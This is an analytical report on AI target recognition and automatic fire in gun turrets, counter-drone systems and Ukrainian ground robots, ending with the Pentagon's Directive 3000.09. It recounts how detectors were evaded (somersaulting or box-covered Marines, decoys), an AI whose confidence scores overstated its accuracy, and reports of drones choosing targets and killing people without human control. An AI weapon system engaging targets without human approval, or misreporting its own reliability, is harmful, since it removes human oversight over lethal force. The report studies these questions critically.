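Distance is the simplest difficulty. On a thermal camera with the same 10-degree view as the one on CROWS, and assuming an image 640 pixels wide, a standing person at 400 metres is about 16 pixels tall and five wide. A metre-long rifle covers nine pixels in length but less than half a pixel in thickness. At one kilometre, the person is about seven pixels by two. An unfired rifle is also roughly as cold as its surroundings and shows up mainly where it blocks the warm body behind it, so a box marked "person with weapon" at that range may rest on a few slightly darker pixels. Zooming in helps but narrows the camera's view.

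Software can also fail when the viewing angle differs from the one in its training images. Don Widener of BAE Systems told Breaking Defense that years of military training images had come from drones looking down, so developers had to retrain the models for a vehicle that looks across the ground. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described such a failure in an experimental program trained to find a missile from an oblique angle. When its developers gave it images from another sensor, looking almost straight down, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence scores suggested 90% accuracy. Those scores would have misled an operator instead of warning her that the results were unreliable.

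Weather can have a similar effect. Bloomberg reported in 2024 on soldiers who used Maven, which GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes as the Pentagon's flagship project for detecting objects in images and video. The soldiers recognised tanks correctly 84% of the time, and the software about 60%. In snow, the software's rate fell below 30%. Those figures come from images taken from above, and newer models probably do better. The Army and its suppliers don't seem to have published comparable figures for vehicle guns.

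Makers hope to fill gaps in the training images with simulated ones. Duality AI, which simulates drones for the XM30, claims that its images can match or exceed real data (Defence Industry Europe, *Duality AI joins U.S. Army’s XM30 programme to advance counter-drone AI technology*). Simulation is cheaper than flying hundreds of drones in fog. But a simulator contains only the kinds of fog and drone that its programmers thought of, so the claim needs testing on real video.

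Enemies will also look for these gaps deliberately. Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how US Marines spent six days helping engineers train a detector to recognise people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. The detector, which had learned from people walking, caught none of the eight. A human sentry would probably have been suspicious of a moving box.

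Ordinary cover works similarly, because a wall or hedge hides part of the shape that the detector needs. Decoys cause the opposite error. A plywood tank with a heater inside can score highly because it has the outline and warmth of a real one. The Army's engineers planned to compare several sensors, and perhaps several vehicles, to detect such tricks, and the Army now trains its models on hidden and camouflaged targets. Both should help, but a detector that reports every half-hidden shape will also report more bushes as targets.

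### Why a high score does not establish hostility

Even without any of these failures, the score reflects only what people labelled in the training data. Someone labelling a photograph can draw a box round a rifle, but she usually can't tell whether the man holding it means to attack, is guarding his sheep or surrendered a minute later. If the developers told her to label people "hostile" anyway, the detector would learn to reproduce her guesses.

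In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 people on the road carried weapons. Suppose nine of them are farmers and local police and one is an attacker. If a well-calibrated detector scores all ten at 0.99, the crew can be almost certain that each is armed, but the chance that any given one is the attacker is still only about one in ten. A better detector could raise the score to 0.999 without changing that chance.

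If the civilians have fled a battle, nine of the ten might be enemy soldiers. The pictures and scores could be the same, but the crew would know the difference from their orders, the radio and the empty houses they had driven past.

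## Bullfrog and other gun turrets against drones

Firing at a small drone by mistake is much less likely to kill someone than firing at a man with a rifle by mistake, because the drone has nobody on board. Small drones have also given armies an urgent reason to automate machine guns, partly because of cost. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reports that an Iranian Shahed attack drone can cost around $35,000, while some of the missiles American forces use against it cost about $4 million each. Machine-gun ammunition is far cheaper, but a gunner aiming by hand will seldom hit something so small and fast.

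### What Bullfrog does by itself

Allen Control Systems, a company in Austin, Texas, makes Bullfrog, a powered mount that aims an ordinary machine gun using cameras and software. With the 7.62 mm M240 gun, it weighs about 300 pounds (136 kg), fires up to 850 rounds a minute and has an effective range of 800 metres. Other versions carry a heavy machine gun, a six-barrelled gun or a 30 mm cannon. The company says Bullfrog can engage drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg).

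According to TechSpot, the software detects, identifies and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator who approves firing. "Identifies" again means only that it classifies the object. *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round* (Mathews, 2025) also describes a person pressing a button to fire. The company told Mathews that a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons would not affect it, because it automates aiming and humans keep full control. But besides aiming, the software also searches the sky and picks out targets.

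These accounts describe a human confirming before the gun fires, but Sengupta's *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* calls the system fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", which normally means that a human can veto firing. In a statement carried by Navy Leaders, the maker's side also calls it "our fully autonomous precision weapons station". The company may be using "autonomous" loosely for marketing, or Bullfrog may have more than one mode.

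In July 2026 Allen Control Systems announced that the Marine Corps had chosen Bullfrog for L-MADIS, an anti-drone system carried on two small all-terrain vehicles, one serving as the command post and the other carrying jamming equipment. A gun would let the Marines shoot at drones that have no radio link to jam, such as those that pilots in Ukraine steer through a fibre-optic cable. Breaking Defense's *Marine Corps selects new robotic weapon system for L-MADIS integration* (2026) puts the initial value of the prototype contract at roughly $6.2 million, citing the company. The company also says that the US Army and Navy have already deployed Bullfrog. The number deployed may be small, because Roaten's *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* describes a $1.5 million Army contract that is still for fitting and testing it.

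The public evidence on Bullfrog's performance comes mainly from its maker. Defense and Munitions' *Allen Control Systems (ACS)* carries the company's account of an Army exercise in California in early 2025, in which Bullfrog "autonomously identified and neutralized" all seven drones within range. An Army captain adjudicated each kill. The account omits the number of rounds fired and the drones' speed. According to the account, the company still had to improve performance in low light and the speed of switching between targets, which matters most against a swarm. More than 40 soldiers qualified on the system in under half an hour each, which is probably enough time to learn the controls but hardly enough to learn when to distrust the system.

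NextGenDefense repeats a claim that Bullfrog misses fewer than 2% of its targets, but doesn't give the range. Bullfrog's maker says the gun points to within one sixtieth of a degree, an error of up to about 23 centimetres at 800 metres. But a drone crossing at 30 metres a second moves over 30 metres before a bullet reaches it at that distance. The gun automatically aims ahead to allow for this, which doesn't help if the drone swerves. The maker's claim of "a cost-per-kill as low as $10" also assumes very few misses, because $10 pays for about 0.7 seconds of fire if each round costs a dollar.

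### Whether the approval step is a lock or a setting

TechSpot noticed that the company's published footage shows Bullfrog switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The company then told The Register, a technology news site, that the gun can identify and target people but cannot engage them without human oversight. Its representative cited "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets", including human combatants.

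This answer is ambiguous. "Human oversight" could mean an operator who approves every shot or a supervisor with a stop button. "Designated targets" could mean everything the gun has picked out, or only the types of target on a protected list, which might not include drones. The second reading would explain why TechSpot and Janes describe different arrangements, but careless wording would explain it equally well.

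The company describes the protection as software, so somebody with the right access can presumably change it. It may still protect well if the company controls updates strictly and the gun records every change of mode. A physical limit would be harder to remove. For example, the gun could fire only while the operator holds down a switch wired directly into the firing mechanism's power supply, so somebody would have to rewire the gun to add an automatic mode.

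Such a switch needs an operator near the gun, but Bullfrog is moving onto uncrewed vehicles. Indian Defense News' *Robotic ULTRA UGV With Bullfrog Turret Showcases Future of Counter-Drone Warfare* (2026) describes it on a robot buggy that plans its own route and can travel about 160 km. UNN's *American engineers integrated the autonomous Bullfrog turret onto the Ukrainian Magura V7* describes it on an uncrewed boat with a range of over 1,400 km. On either vehicle, the operator's approval is only a signal to a computer, like a trigger press on CROWS, so nothing physical at the operator's end can prevent an unapproved shot. The boat is meant for surface targets, which often have people on board, as well as drones, and UNN reports that the operator still gives the final command.

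Designers could also limit where the gun can fire. Some bombers in the Second World War had cut-outs that stopped gunners from hitting their own aircraft's tail. A similar device could block all fire less than ten degrees above the horizon, which would protect people standing on level ground nearby. But a drone 200 metres away and 20 metres up is less than six degrees above the horizon, so the device would also stop the gun from firing at many attacking drones. Customers who want one gun for both drones and ground targets would also refuse it.

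### New software for CROWS, and Slinger's levels of autonomy

The Army is also trying to make its existing CROWS stations effective against drones. In April 2026 its engineers tested software called Simultaneous Weapon Autonomy Technology for Fire Control (SWAT-FC) at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. According to Barth (2026), a CROWS shot down drones from a moving vehicle. The software combines data from the vehicle's sensors to keep the gun on a small moving target. The published account covers aiming but not who selects the target or gives the order to fire. The team called the results promising but released no hit rates. It plans to repeat the tests with faster vehicles and drones.

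The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, is seeking aided target recognition for CROWS through *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement*, a call to companies with a deadline of 15 May 2026. The software has to detect drones at about 600 metres, and the gun has to engage them at no less than about 100 metres. If the software fails, the station must go back to working as it did before. Companies whose products breach the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI face disqualification.

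The call also requires "human-in-the-loop functionality". Taken literally, this means a human must be able to approve each shot, so a gun that also has an automatic mode could meet the requirement. It names "vehicular and man-sized targets" as a secondary focus. Its second part, on new or heavily modified stations, calls for the ability to engage several targets and better performance against the traditional targets of remote guns, which include people.

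EOS, an Australian maker of remote weapon stations, is more open about offering a choice. On 15 October 2025, it announced that its Slinger station would get aided target recognition and "selectable levels of autonomy" (European Security & Defence, 2025). Slinger has a 30 mm cannon, and Al Jundi's *EOS Develops Enhanced “Slinger” Counter-UAS Remote Weapon System* gives it an effective range beyond 800 metres. In its release, EOS promises help with detection, classification and engagement but does not define the levels of autonomy. At the highest level, the station might turn the gun and wait for approval, or it might fire without it. A buyer would need to know which, and whether a soldier in the field can select that level.

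### Seventeen seconds

The figures in the American call give a rough estimate of how long an operator has to respond. A drone flying straight at the gun at 30 metres a second covers the 500 metres between detection and the 100-metre line in 16.7 seconds. If ten drones arrive together, one gun has less than 1.7 seconds for each, including the time to turn, fire and check the result.

Suppose the gun needs two seconds per drone, and an operator needs three seconds to look at one drone properly or four to look at the whole group. The table shows how many of the ten drones are hit before they cross the line.

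| How the crew approves fire | One gun | Two guns, each with an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Approve one drone, fire, then look at the next | 3 | 6 |
| Look at the next drone while the gun fires | 4 | 8 |
| Approve the whole group once | 6 | 10 |
| Automatic fire | 8 | 10 |

One gun fails against ten drones even when it fires automatically. With two guns, a single approval for the whole group of drones works as well as automatic fire. An army that requires separate confirmation for every drone needs a third gun and a third operator. It could choose to accept the added expense and the danger to another soldier.

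The table assumes that the gun can hit a drone as soon as the system detects it. The second part of the call requires much less, only hits on a small drone crossing at 7 metres a second, at 50 to 200 metres. If a gun can hit only within 200 metres, it has 3.3 seconds to fire at a fast attacker before the drone reaches the 100-metre line, enough time to stop one drone. The operator has already had more than 13 seconds to look at the drone while it was out of reach, and could approve firing on it in advance. Removing her would gain nothing, because the gun's short reach limits how many drones it can stop.

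By contrast, when a drone comes over a line of trees only 200 metres away, individual confirmation is too slow even if there is only one drone. The operator takes three seconds to look and the gun takes two to shoot, by which time the drone is 50 metres from the vehicle. Automatic fire would hit it at 140 metres. A better screen would save the operator perhaps a second.

An operator can usually confirm each target when drones arrive one at a time or a few seconds apart over open ground. If many appear at once and the operator can see them all, approving the group is a reasonable alternative, provided that the approval covers only the drones then on screen and expires within seconds. Any drone that appears later would need a new approval.

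When drones keep appearing at close range, the realistic choice is to approve fire across an area rather than at each drone. An officer might allow the gun to fire at any drone in the northern sector for the next ten minutes. He can know that his own side has grounded its drones and that no helicopter is due, but he hasn't seen the drones the gun will shoot. This is automatic fire within limits, even if a soldier sits beside the gun with a stop button. She has under two seconds for each target, so she can shut down the whole defence but will rarely manage to spare a single friendly drone.

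### The case for automatic fire at drones

As with the missiles that the naval gun Phalanx shoots down, a mistaken shot at a drone usually destroys only a machine, while mistakenly holding fire may kill everyone in the vehicle. That justifies a low threshold for firing. Time is also short. Defense Daily's *DIU Solicits For Speedy, Autonomous Counter-Drone Command And Control Capability* reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, in a separate call for command software, warned that current systems are too slow to deal with drones.

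TechSpot argues that the final button press means little when software has selected, tracked and recommended the target. This is fair when an operator has to press the button ten times in 17 seconds. She delays the shots without adding much judgement, and keeping her in that role lets the army blame her for mistakes she had no time to prevent. But the argument is too strong when an operator has ten seconds and a clear picture, because she may recognise a drone from her own unit.

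When the target really is a hostile drone, all this makes the case for firing without human confirmation at least as strong as it is for Phalanx. But the sky over an army is more crowded than the sea around a warship, so it is harder to be sure what the target is.

### What else the gun might hit

Friendly drones are the most likely victims of mistaken fire. Both sides in a war may buy the same commercial models, and a reconnaissance drone returning home approaches from the enemy's direction, as an attacker would. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Counter-UAS & Counter UxS* lists a need for an identification system to protect the Corps' own uncrewed craft from autonomous weapons. Transponders would help, but they add weight and cost, and a radio signal that identifies a drone to friendly forces may also reveal it to the enemy. A unit can tolerate losing a few drones, but shooting down its only reconnaissance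 drone may be a more serious mistake.

A mistake about a crewed aircraft would be far worse. A helicopter slowing to land passes through 30 metres a second, the speed given in the American call. To a camera, a 15-metre helicopter at three kilometres looks as wide as a half-metre drone at 100 metres. Shape and movement should usually distinguish them, and a laser rangefinder would measure the distance, but the call states a preference for passive methods, which don't give away the gun's position. Some bullets can reach the helicopter at three kilometres, although that is beyond the gun's effective range, and at 500 metres it is an easy target. Safe automatic fire therefore depends on somebody keeping crewed aircraft out of the area, but a helicopter collecting wounded soldiers may arrive with little notice.

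Firing at a bird is a less serious mistake, but there are many more birds. Military Times mentions telling drones from birds among the new software's tasks. Suppose 1,000 birds and two drones pass a vehicle in a day, and the software mistakes 1% of the birds for drones. The gun would then fire at ten birds, five times the number of drones. Each burst uses ammunition, shows the enemy where the vehicle is and sends more bullets into the air.

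A two-second burst at 850 rounds a minute fires 28 bullets. Most will probably miss a small drone, and a 7.62 mm bullet can fly more than three kilometres. Firing one such burst at each of ten drones could scatter well over 200 bullets across the surrounding country. In a town, those bullets could kill more people than the drones would have.

Human confirmation does little to reduce this danger, because the operator's camera shows a drone against the sky and not the school two kilometres behind it. No-fire zones like those on CROWS would work better, if the software updates them as the vehicle moves. Ammunition that bursts into fragments, such as Slinger's, can also reduce the danger because fragments lose speed faster than whole bullets, although a shell that fails to burst still falls to the ground whole. CUAS Hub reports that the Pentagon has also called for alternatives to ordinary guns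 that can stop drones with little risk to civilians, infrastructure and friendly forces.

These risks are small for a convoy in empty desert with its own drones grounded and no aircraft expected, so automatic fire at drones seems justified there. The risks are greater around an airport or in an inhabited town, and a faster gun increases them.

### From drones to people

Most of an automatic gun built for use against drones, including the mount, cameras and machine gun, can also be used against people. The American call is for new stations that can aim from 10 degrees below the horizon to straight overhead, a range that includes the ground around the vehicle. People are also easier to hit, because a standing man looks several times taller than a small drone at the same distance and moves more slowly.

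Three things have to change in the software. First, the detector needs classes such as "person" or "vehicle", which its developers may already have included. Second, the system has to propose these classes as targets. Third, somebody has to permit automatic fire at the new classes as well as at drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's secondary focus covers the first two changes but still requires a human in the loop. According to the company, Bullfrog can already target people, so perhaps only the third change remains.

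Fire-control software is already being adapted from one kind of target to another. The Army took the fire control in SWAT-FC from a scout helicopter programme and adapted it to shoot upwards at drones. The helicopter's gun would presumably have fired mostly at the ground. The Department of War notes that the Army can share this software and later improvements across its forces. Shared updates are a good way to fix faults on thousands of guns, but they would change what those guns are permitted to do just as quickly. Shephard's *Smartshooter seeks US military interest in remote control fire control stations* reports that Smart Shooter, the company behind the remote gun in Hebron, has also offered the US military a small station that it pairs with a radar to track drones.

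An army may not make the last change. Soldiers have fired CROWS at people for two decades, but it has never fired at anyone automatically, and Pentagon policy may require a new review before the military changes a gun's targets. Refusing to build anti-drone guns wouldn't remove the danger, though. The U.S. Army's *Magic Bullets* calls it "trivial" to make an automated system that detects, tracks and shoots a person, and says a hobbyist could do it in a garage.

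Good results against drones could make automatic fire against people look safer than it is. If the gun destroyed 500 drones and no friendly aircraft in a year, a commander short of sentries might reasonably trust its aim and its detector. But he would learn nothing from those engagements about whether it can recognise a farmer, because a man walking towards a vehicle with a rifle may not intend to attack, whereas a drone diving at the vehicle clearly is attacking. An army could guard against this mistake by approving automatic fire separately for each class of target, and by not letting the unit that uses the gun add classes itself.

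## Gun turrets and armed ground robots in Ukraine

Most of the evidence on Bullfrog comes from exercises. Ukrainian forces have used similar turrets against drones in combat. They also fire at Russian soldiers with remotely operated machine guns in trenches and on small tracked robots. The results are reported mainly by the units and companies involved, which use them to raise money and sell weapons.

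### Sky Sentinel

Sky Sentinel is an automatic turret with a 12.7 mm M2 machine gun. Ukraine uses it as a cheap last defence against Russia's Shahed-type attack drones. RBC-Ukraine's *В Киеве работает более 12 турелей Sky Sentinel* reports that Ukrainian engineers developed it, but their company's name is secret. One turret costs about $150,000, and the government's fundraising platform, UNITED24, has collected about $3.3 million for 22 of them. Five went to a battalion in the Sumy region in August 2026. On 4 October President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Kyiv had more than 12 and that the surrounding region would get another eight.

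UNITED24 estimates that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets. The air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, puts their range at about one kilometre, in favourable conditions only, according to Báo Mới's *Ukraine lần đầu dùng hệ thống súng máy kết hợp AI*. At that range, 30 turrets could cover about 94 square kilometres, roughly a ninth of Kyiv, so they can protect bridges and power stations but not the whole city.

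Ihnat confirmed that the turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, and RBC-Ukraine reports that a prototype shot down four Shaheds at the front in May 2025. The success rate is unknown because the number of drones that got past the turrets is not public. A report from Ukraine's General Staff praises the turret's performance against fast drones in exercises. A soldier quoted in the report says the software takes a fraction of a second to work out where to aim, to within a metre. UNITED24 (2026) claims the turrets detect targets even in difficult weather, but the U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) lists bad weather among their weaknesses.

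Accounts also conflict on whether a human must authorise the turret to fire. According to UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Drones*, the turret needs only radar data and then detects, tracks and fires "All on its own". ITC.ua's *Hunter of Shahed* describes a turret that needs human authorisation before it fires. UNITED24 Media explains that no soldier has to aim the gun by hand, which does not rule out a soldier approving the shot. A later report on a vehicle-mounted version mentions an operator's station with a monitor and control panel. The turret may well be able to fire either with or without human authorisation, depending on its settings.

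If it does fire by itself, the main danger, as with Bullfrog, is to friendly aircraft. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so airliners are not at risk. But Ukrainian F-16s hunt the same jet drones, and Báo Mới reports that a shortage of missiles sometimes forces their pilots to close in and use cannon. Zelensky also wants the turrets to work alongside interceptor drones, and the turrets could hit those too.

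Russia has a comparable turret called Kalitka. Rambler's *Киев установил Sky Sentinel против «Гераней»* mentions a video in which the turret shot down a Ukrainian drone with 37 rounds.

### Remote guns in the trenches

Oleksandr Yabchanka, a commander in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, asked on Facebook for a remote-controlled machine gun to help defend a supply road near Bakhmut. The Ukrainian company Roboneers built a working prototype within months. His soldiers could then sit in the trench with coffee and cigarettes "and shoot at the Russians", he told Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano, whose 2024 article appeared in the NZ Herald.

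Another Ukrainian company, DevDroid, makes a turret called Wolly, which soldiers operate with a tablet and a PlayStation controller. It can lock on to a target up to 1,000 metres away and jump between stored positions. The software draws boxes around people on the screen, and the operator presses a button to fire. The makers told reporters that it would be easy to build a gun that didn't need the button. The number of these turrets in use is not public.

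DevDroid still requires an operator to press a button to fire because of the risk of friendly fire. A company representative, Vadym, explained in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that software may fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, since both may be wearing the same uniform. This casts doubt on StrategyPage's *Ukraine Creates a Killer Robot* (2023), which credits DevDroid's software with being able to tell them apart. Vadym said of automatic fire, "We can enable it", but he wanted more experience and feedback from the army first.

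It is less clear whether the Wolly 40, a turret with a grenade launcher, fires without an order. Mykola Zinkevych, known as Makar, commands NC13, a ground robot company in the 3rd Assault Brigade. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026), he says that a soldier can mark the boundaries of a wood and that, if infantry are moving there, the turret "will independently engage targets across that zone". He may mean that the turret opens fire by itself. But he adds that it fires in a zigzag pattern, so he may only mean that it spreads its grenades over the area after a soldier orders it to fire. The second reading seems more likely, because he also describes software that alerts an operator when someone approaches. Even then, nobody looks at each person in the wood before the grenades land, which is also true of ordinary artillery.

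### A robot at a crossroads

Ukrainska Pravda reports that Ukraine had bought nearly 15,000 ground robots by 2025. Many carry supplies or evacuate the wounded, and the number with guns is not public. The best-known armed model is DevDroid's Droid TW 12.7, a tracked buggy with an M2 machine gun. *Our terminator* (2025), published by the Ukrainian army outlet ArmyInform, announced that one of these robots had spent 45 consecutive days on combat duty and had stopped every Russian attempt to break through. NC13 operated the robot and lost nobody.

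Small drones watched the crossroads, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Once the drones had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired from some 10 kilometres away. He therefore had a second view of the target, like the operators on the Gaza fence.

In Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*, Zinkevych says that the robot served at several positions, not only the crossroads, and left every two days for about four hours of maintenance, later cut to two hours. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* adds that it withdrew to cover each evening. These breaks make the six-week claim more believable, since the robot would have needed to recharge, but they also make the achievement smaller. Washington Technology dates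 the operation to the summer of 2025, but Business Insider reports that NC13 was formed only that September and puts the mission in December. The unit hasn't said how many rounds the robot fired or how many people it hit.

DevDroid also claims that a smaller model, the Droid TW-7.62, killed two Russians waiting in ambush and then drove back an assault. A soldier operated it, according to RazomUA's *Droid TW‑7.62 by DevDroid repelled an assault*.

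Such successes are far from routine. Only five of 13 manufacturers passed a live-fire test that the 3rd Assault Brigade helped to run. A single jammed round can disable a gun if nobody is near enough to clear it. One officer said that in some conditions the robots fail to arrive four times out of five, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

Operators use the software on these robots mostly to keep watch. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms* describes one mode that alerts the operator to any movement and another that detects only people. Ukrainska Pravda reports that one operator can cover three or four sectors this way. But if people appear in two sectors at once, the operator has to leave one unwatched or judge both in a hurry.

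### When the link fails

All these remote guns depend on a connection to their operators, and both armies jam radio signals along the whole front. When the connection fails, a gun can stop firing, keep attacking a target the operator has already approved, or select targets itself.

With Ukraine's flying drones, the pilot commonly picks a target and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, even if jamming has cut the pilot's connection. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a pilot describes hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, which he says he could not have done without this software. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, set the same goal in Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*: "when we have no connection, we can still lead the drone to the target".

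The method suits a drone because the drone attacks once, within seconds of the pilot's choice, and destroys itself. A machine gun is still in place after an attack, with most of its ammunition left. If the approved target runs behind a wall and another man comes out, the tracker may follow the wrong man. Without a link, the operator can't correct the tracker, or call off the gun if the target drops his rifle. An approval that outlasts the link therefore needs a short time limit, and it should lapse as soon as the tracker loses sight of the target.

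DevDroid's guns and robots fire only on an operator's command, so they presumably can't fire when no command can reach them, though they may still track people and the robots may still drive. One Ukrainian commander told Ukrainska Pravda that artificial intelligence helps offset unreliable signals, but didn't specify whether that includes firing. If Sky Sentinel fires by itself, as UNITED24 Media describes, it could carry on without an operator as long as it had radar data, but if ITC.ua is right that it needs an operator to fire, it would have to wait for one.

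A gun that stops firing when it loses contact with its operator can be overrun. A Russian soldier 300 metres away who runs at three metres a second reaches it in 100 seconds. An interruption of ten seconds makes little difference, but several minutes of jamming could lose the position. This is the best argument for letting a ground gun choose its own targets, and a stronger one than saving the second or two an operator takes to approve a shot.

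Armies can often keep the operator connected to the gun. The Lowy Institute mentions satellite links with backup radios and airborne relays. A gun in a trench can also use a cable, which nobody can jam, and StrategyPage describes DevDroid's early turret working over one. But shells do cut cables, and a moving robot can't always trail one. An army that has tried these remedies needs automatic fire only if every link fails during an assault and no soldier is close enough to take over. By then the gun has probably also lost the video from the drones overhead, so it would have less information than usual for telling whether the men running towards it were Russians attacking or Ukrainians retreating.

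### Two reports of drones that chose their own targets

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in a "Terminator Mode", with no human in control. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed.

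The claim that ten autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers has little support. It comes from one man in the drone business, and nobody saw the attack. AI Directory's *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers* reports that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russians, and the team concluded that the ten drones had killed them. The area was heavily contested, so something else could have killed them.

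The second report, Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, concerns an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian investigators describe drones with cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. People had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and the investigators believe it then picked its exact target, probably the propane tanks, by itself. It hit a wall instead.

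This account is much better supported. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the computers in two recovered drones. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the newspaper did not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three. A missing antenna proves only that nobody was steering, since a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without choosing a target. The strongest evidence is code that reportedly lists the kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise, but only the Ukrainian side has described it. In any case, people chose to attack a petrol station in a city.

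### Ukrainians disagree about human confirmation

Fedorov, who was defence minister for six months until his dismissal in July 2026, has argued most strongly for autonomy. "The world needs security, and only autonomous weapons can ensure it," he told Kramer in *Enter the killer robots*. After his dismissal, he said that sensors, drones and machine guns on "auto-turrets" could replace most front-line infantry (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He did not explain whether a person would approve each shot from those turrets. He also said that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses its own targets.

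The deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, was more cautious in the BBC's report. He wanted a human to make the final decision where civilians or surrendering soldiers might be involved, with software making it "easier to decide". A spokesman for the 3rd Army Corps, to which NC13 belongs, told Washington Technology that a soldier must control and coordinate everything in war. In the same article, the analyst Olena Kryzhanivska warned that children and elderly people still live where Ukrainian forces fight. She said Ukrainians were against letting ground robots decide to kill, but that claim is too broad if it includes Fedorov.

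Some generals have called Fedorov's ideas naive. Their published complaint is that robots can't do the work of infantry in muddy trenches, which isn't evidence that the generals insist on human confirmation before firing.

Fedorov's main argument is that robots save soldiers' lives, and Ukraine is severely short of infantry. This is a strong argument for remote guns, but a much weaker one for removing the operator, who at the crossroads was already 10 kilometres from the gun. Automatic fire would mostly save trained operators' time, which is also scarce, but that is a smaller benefit to weigh against the risk of shooting one's own soldiers.

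For guns aimed at drones, however, The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* argues that more soldiers and civilians may die if a human has to approve every interception during a mass drone attack than if a supervised system fires by itself. One can accept this argument for Sky Sentinel and still agree with DevDroid about guns aimed at people.

The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a think-tank finding that Ukrainian operators are "in the loop" because they can override autonomous functions at any time. An override lets operators veto an action but does not require them to confirm it first, a difference that the phrase "in the loop" can hide.

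### Surrendering to a robot

In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian dugout in the Kharkiv region with an explosive drone and then a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines. As it prepared to send in a second robot, two survivors threw out a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. A drone then led them to Ukrainian infantry, according to Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering*. Neither robot had a gun, but the operators, like a gunner, had to decide whether to keep attacking, and to do so they had to read a handwritten sign through a camera.

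In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed robot, a Droid TW-7.62, near Lyman. Al Jazeera's *What do Ukraine’s robot soldiers mean for the future of warfare?* describes footage from DevDroid in which the men, wearing white camouflage, raise their hands in front of the robot and obey spoken orders. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* adds that they approached one by one, took off their gear and lay down. The operator could thus check their intentions in stages, since each obeyed order was another reason to hold fire. According to Futurism, a second drone seems to have been watching.

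Euromaidan Press calls this robot autonomous, but Al Jazeera reports that human operators have so far remained in control of Ukraine's ground robots. DevDroid's head of research, Oleg Fedoryshyn, suspects that Ukrainian soldiers were also nearby. He said in *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender* (2026) that a prisoner who sets off a grenade beside a robot will only "destroy some metal". The robot's operator, like a CROWS gunner behind armour, can therefore wait more safely before firing at people who are surrendering, whom the law of war protects.

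Software that recognises raised hands as a sign of surrender, like that of the South Korean SGR-A1, would also need to recognise a scrap of cardboard held out of a hole in the ground, and any other signal a frightened person might improvise.

People may surrender to a robot without knowing it is one, as Russians did near Huliaipole when they heard its machine gun, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026). Soldiers following the robot took them prisoner. If the robot had been alone, the Russians might have signalled to a human they imagined somewhere outside the robot's camera view.

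Fedorov said that more than 100 Russians surrendered to Ukrainian unmanned systems last winter, a figure that covers more than armed ground robots. There is no matching count of people shot while trying to surrender, and armies rarely publish footage of such shootings.

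## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, determines whether an American gun may fire by itself, as Ukraine's Sky Sentinel reportedly can. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. The department replaced it with a longer edition in January 2023. The directive binds the department's staff and forces, but it isn't a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it.

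The directive does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often assume it does and officials encourage the belief. A Pentagon official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop".

### Who selects the target

The current edition of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator and even time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to engage. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is classed as operator-supervised if it is designed to let a supervisor stop it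 "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A gun that needs human confirmation is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that a human can only veto is autonomous.

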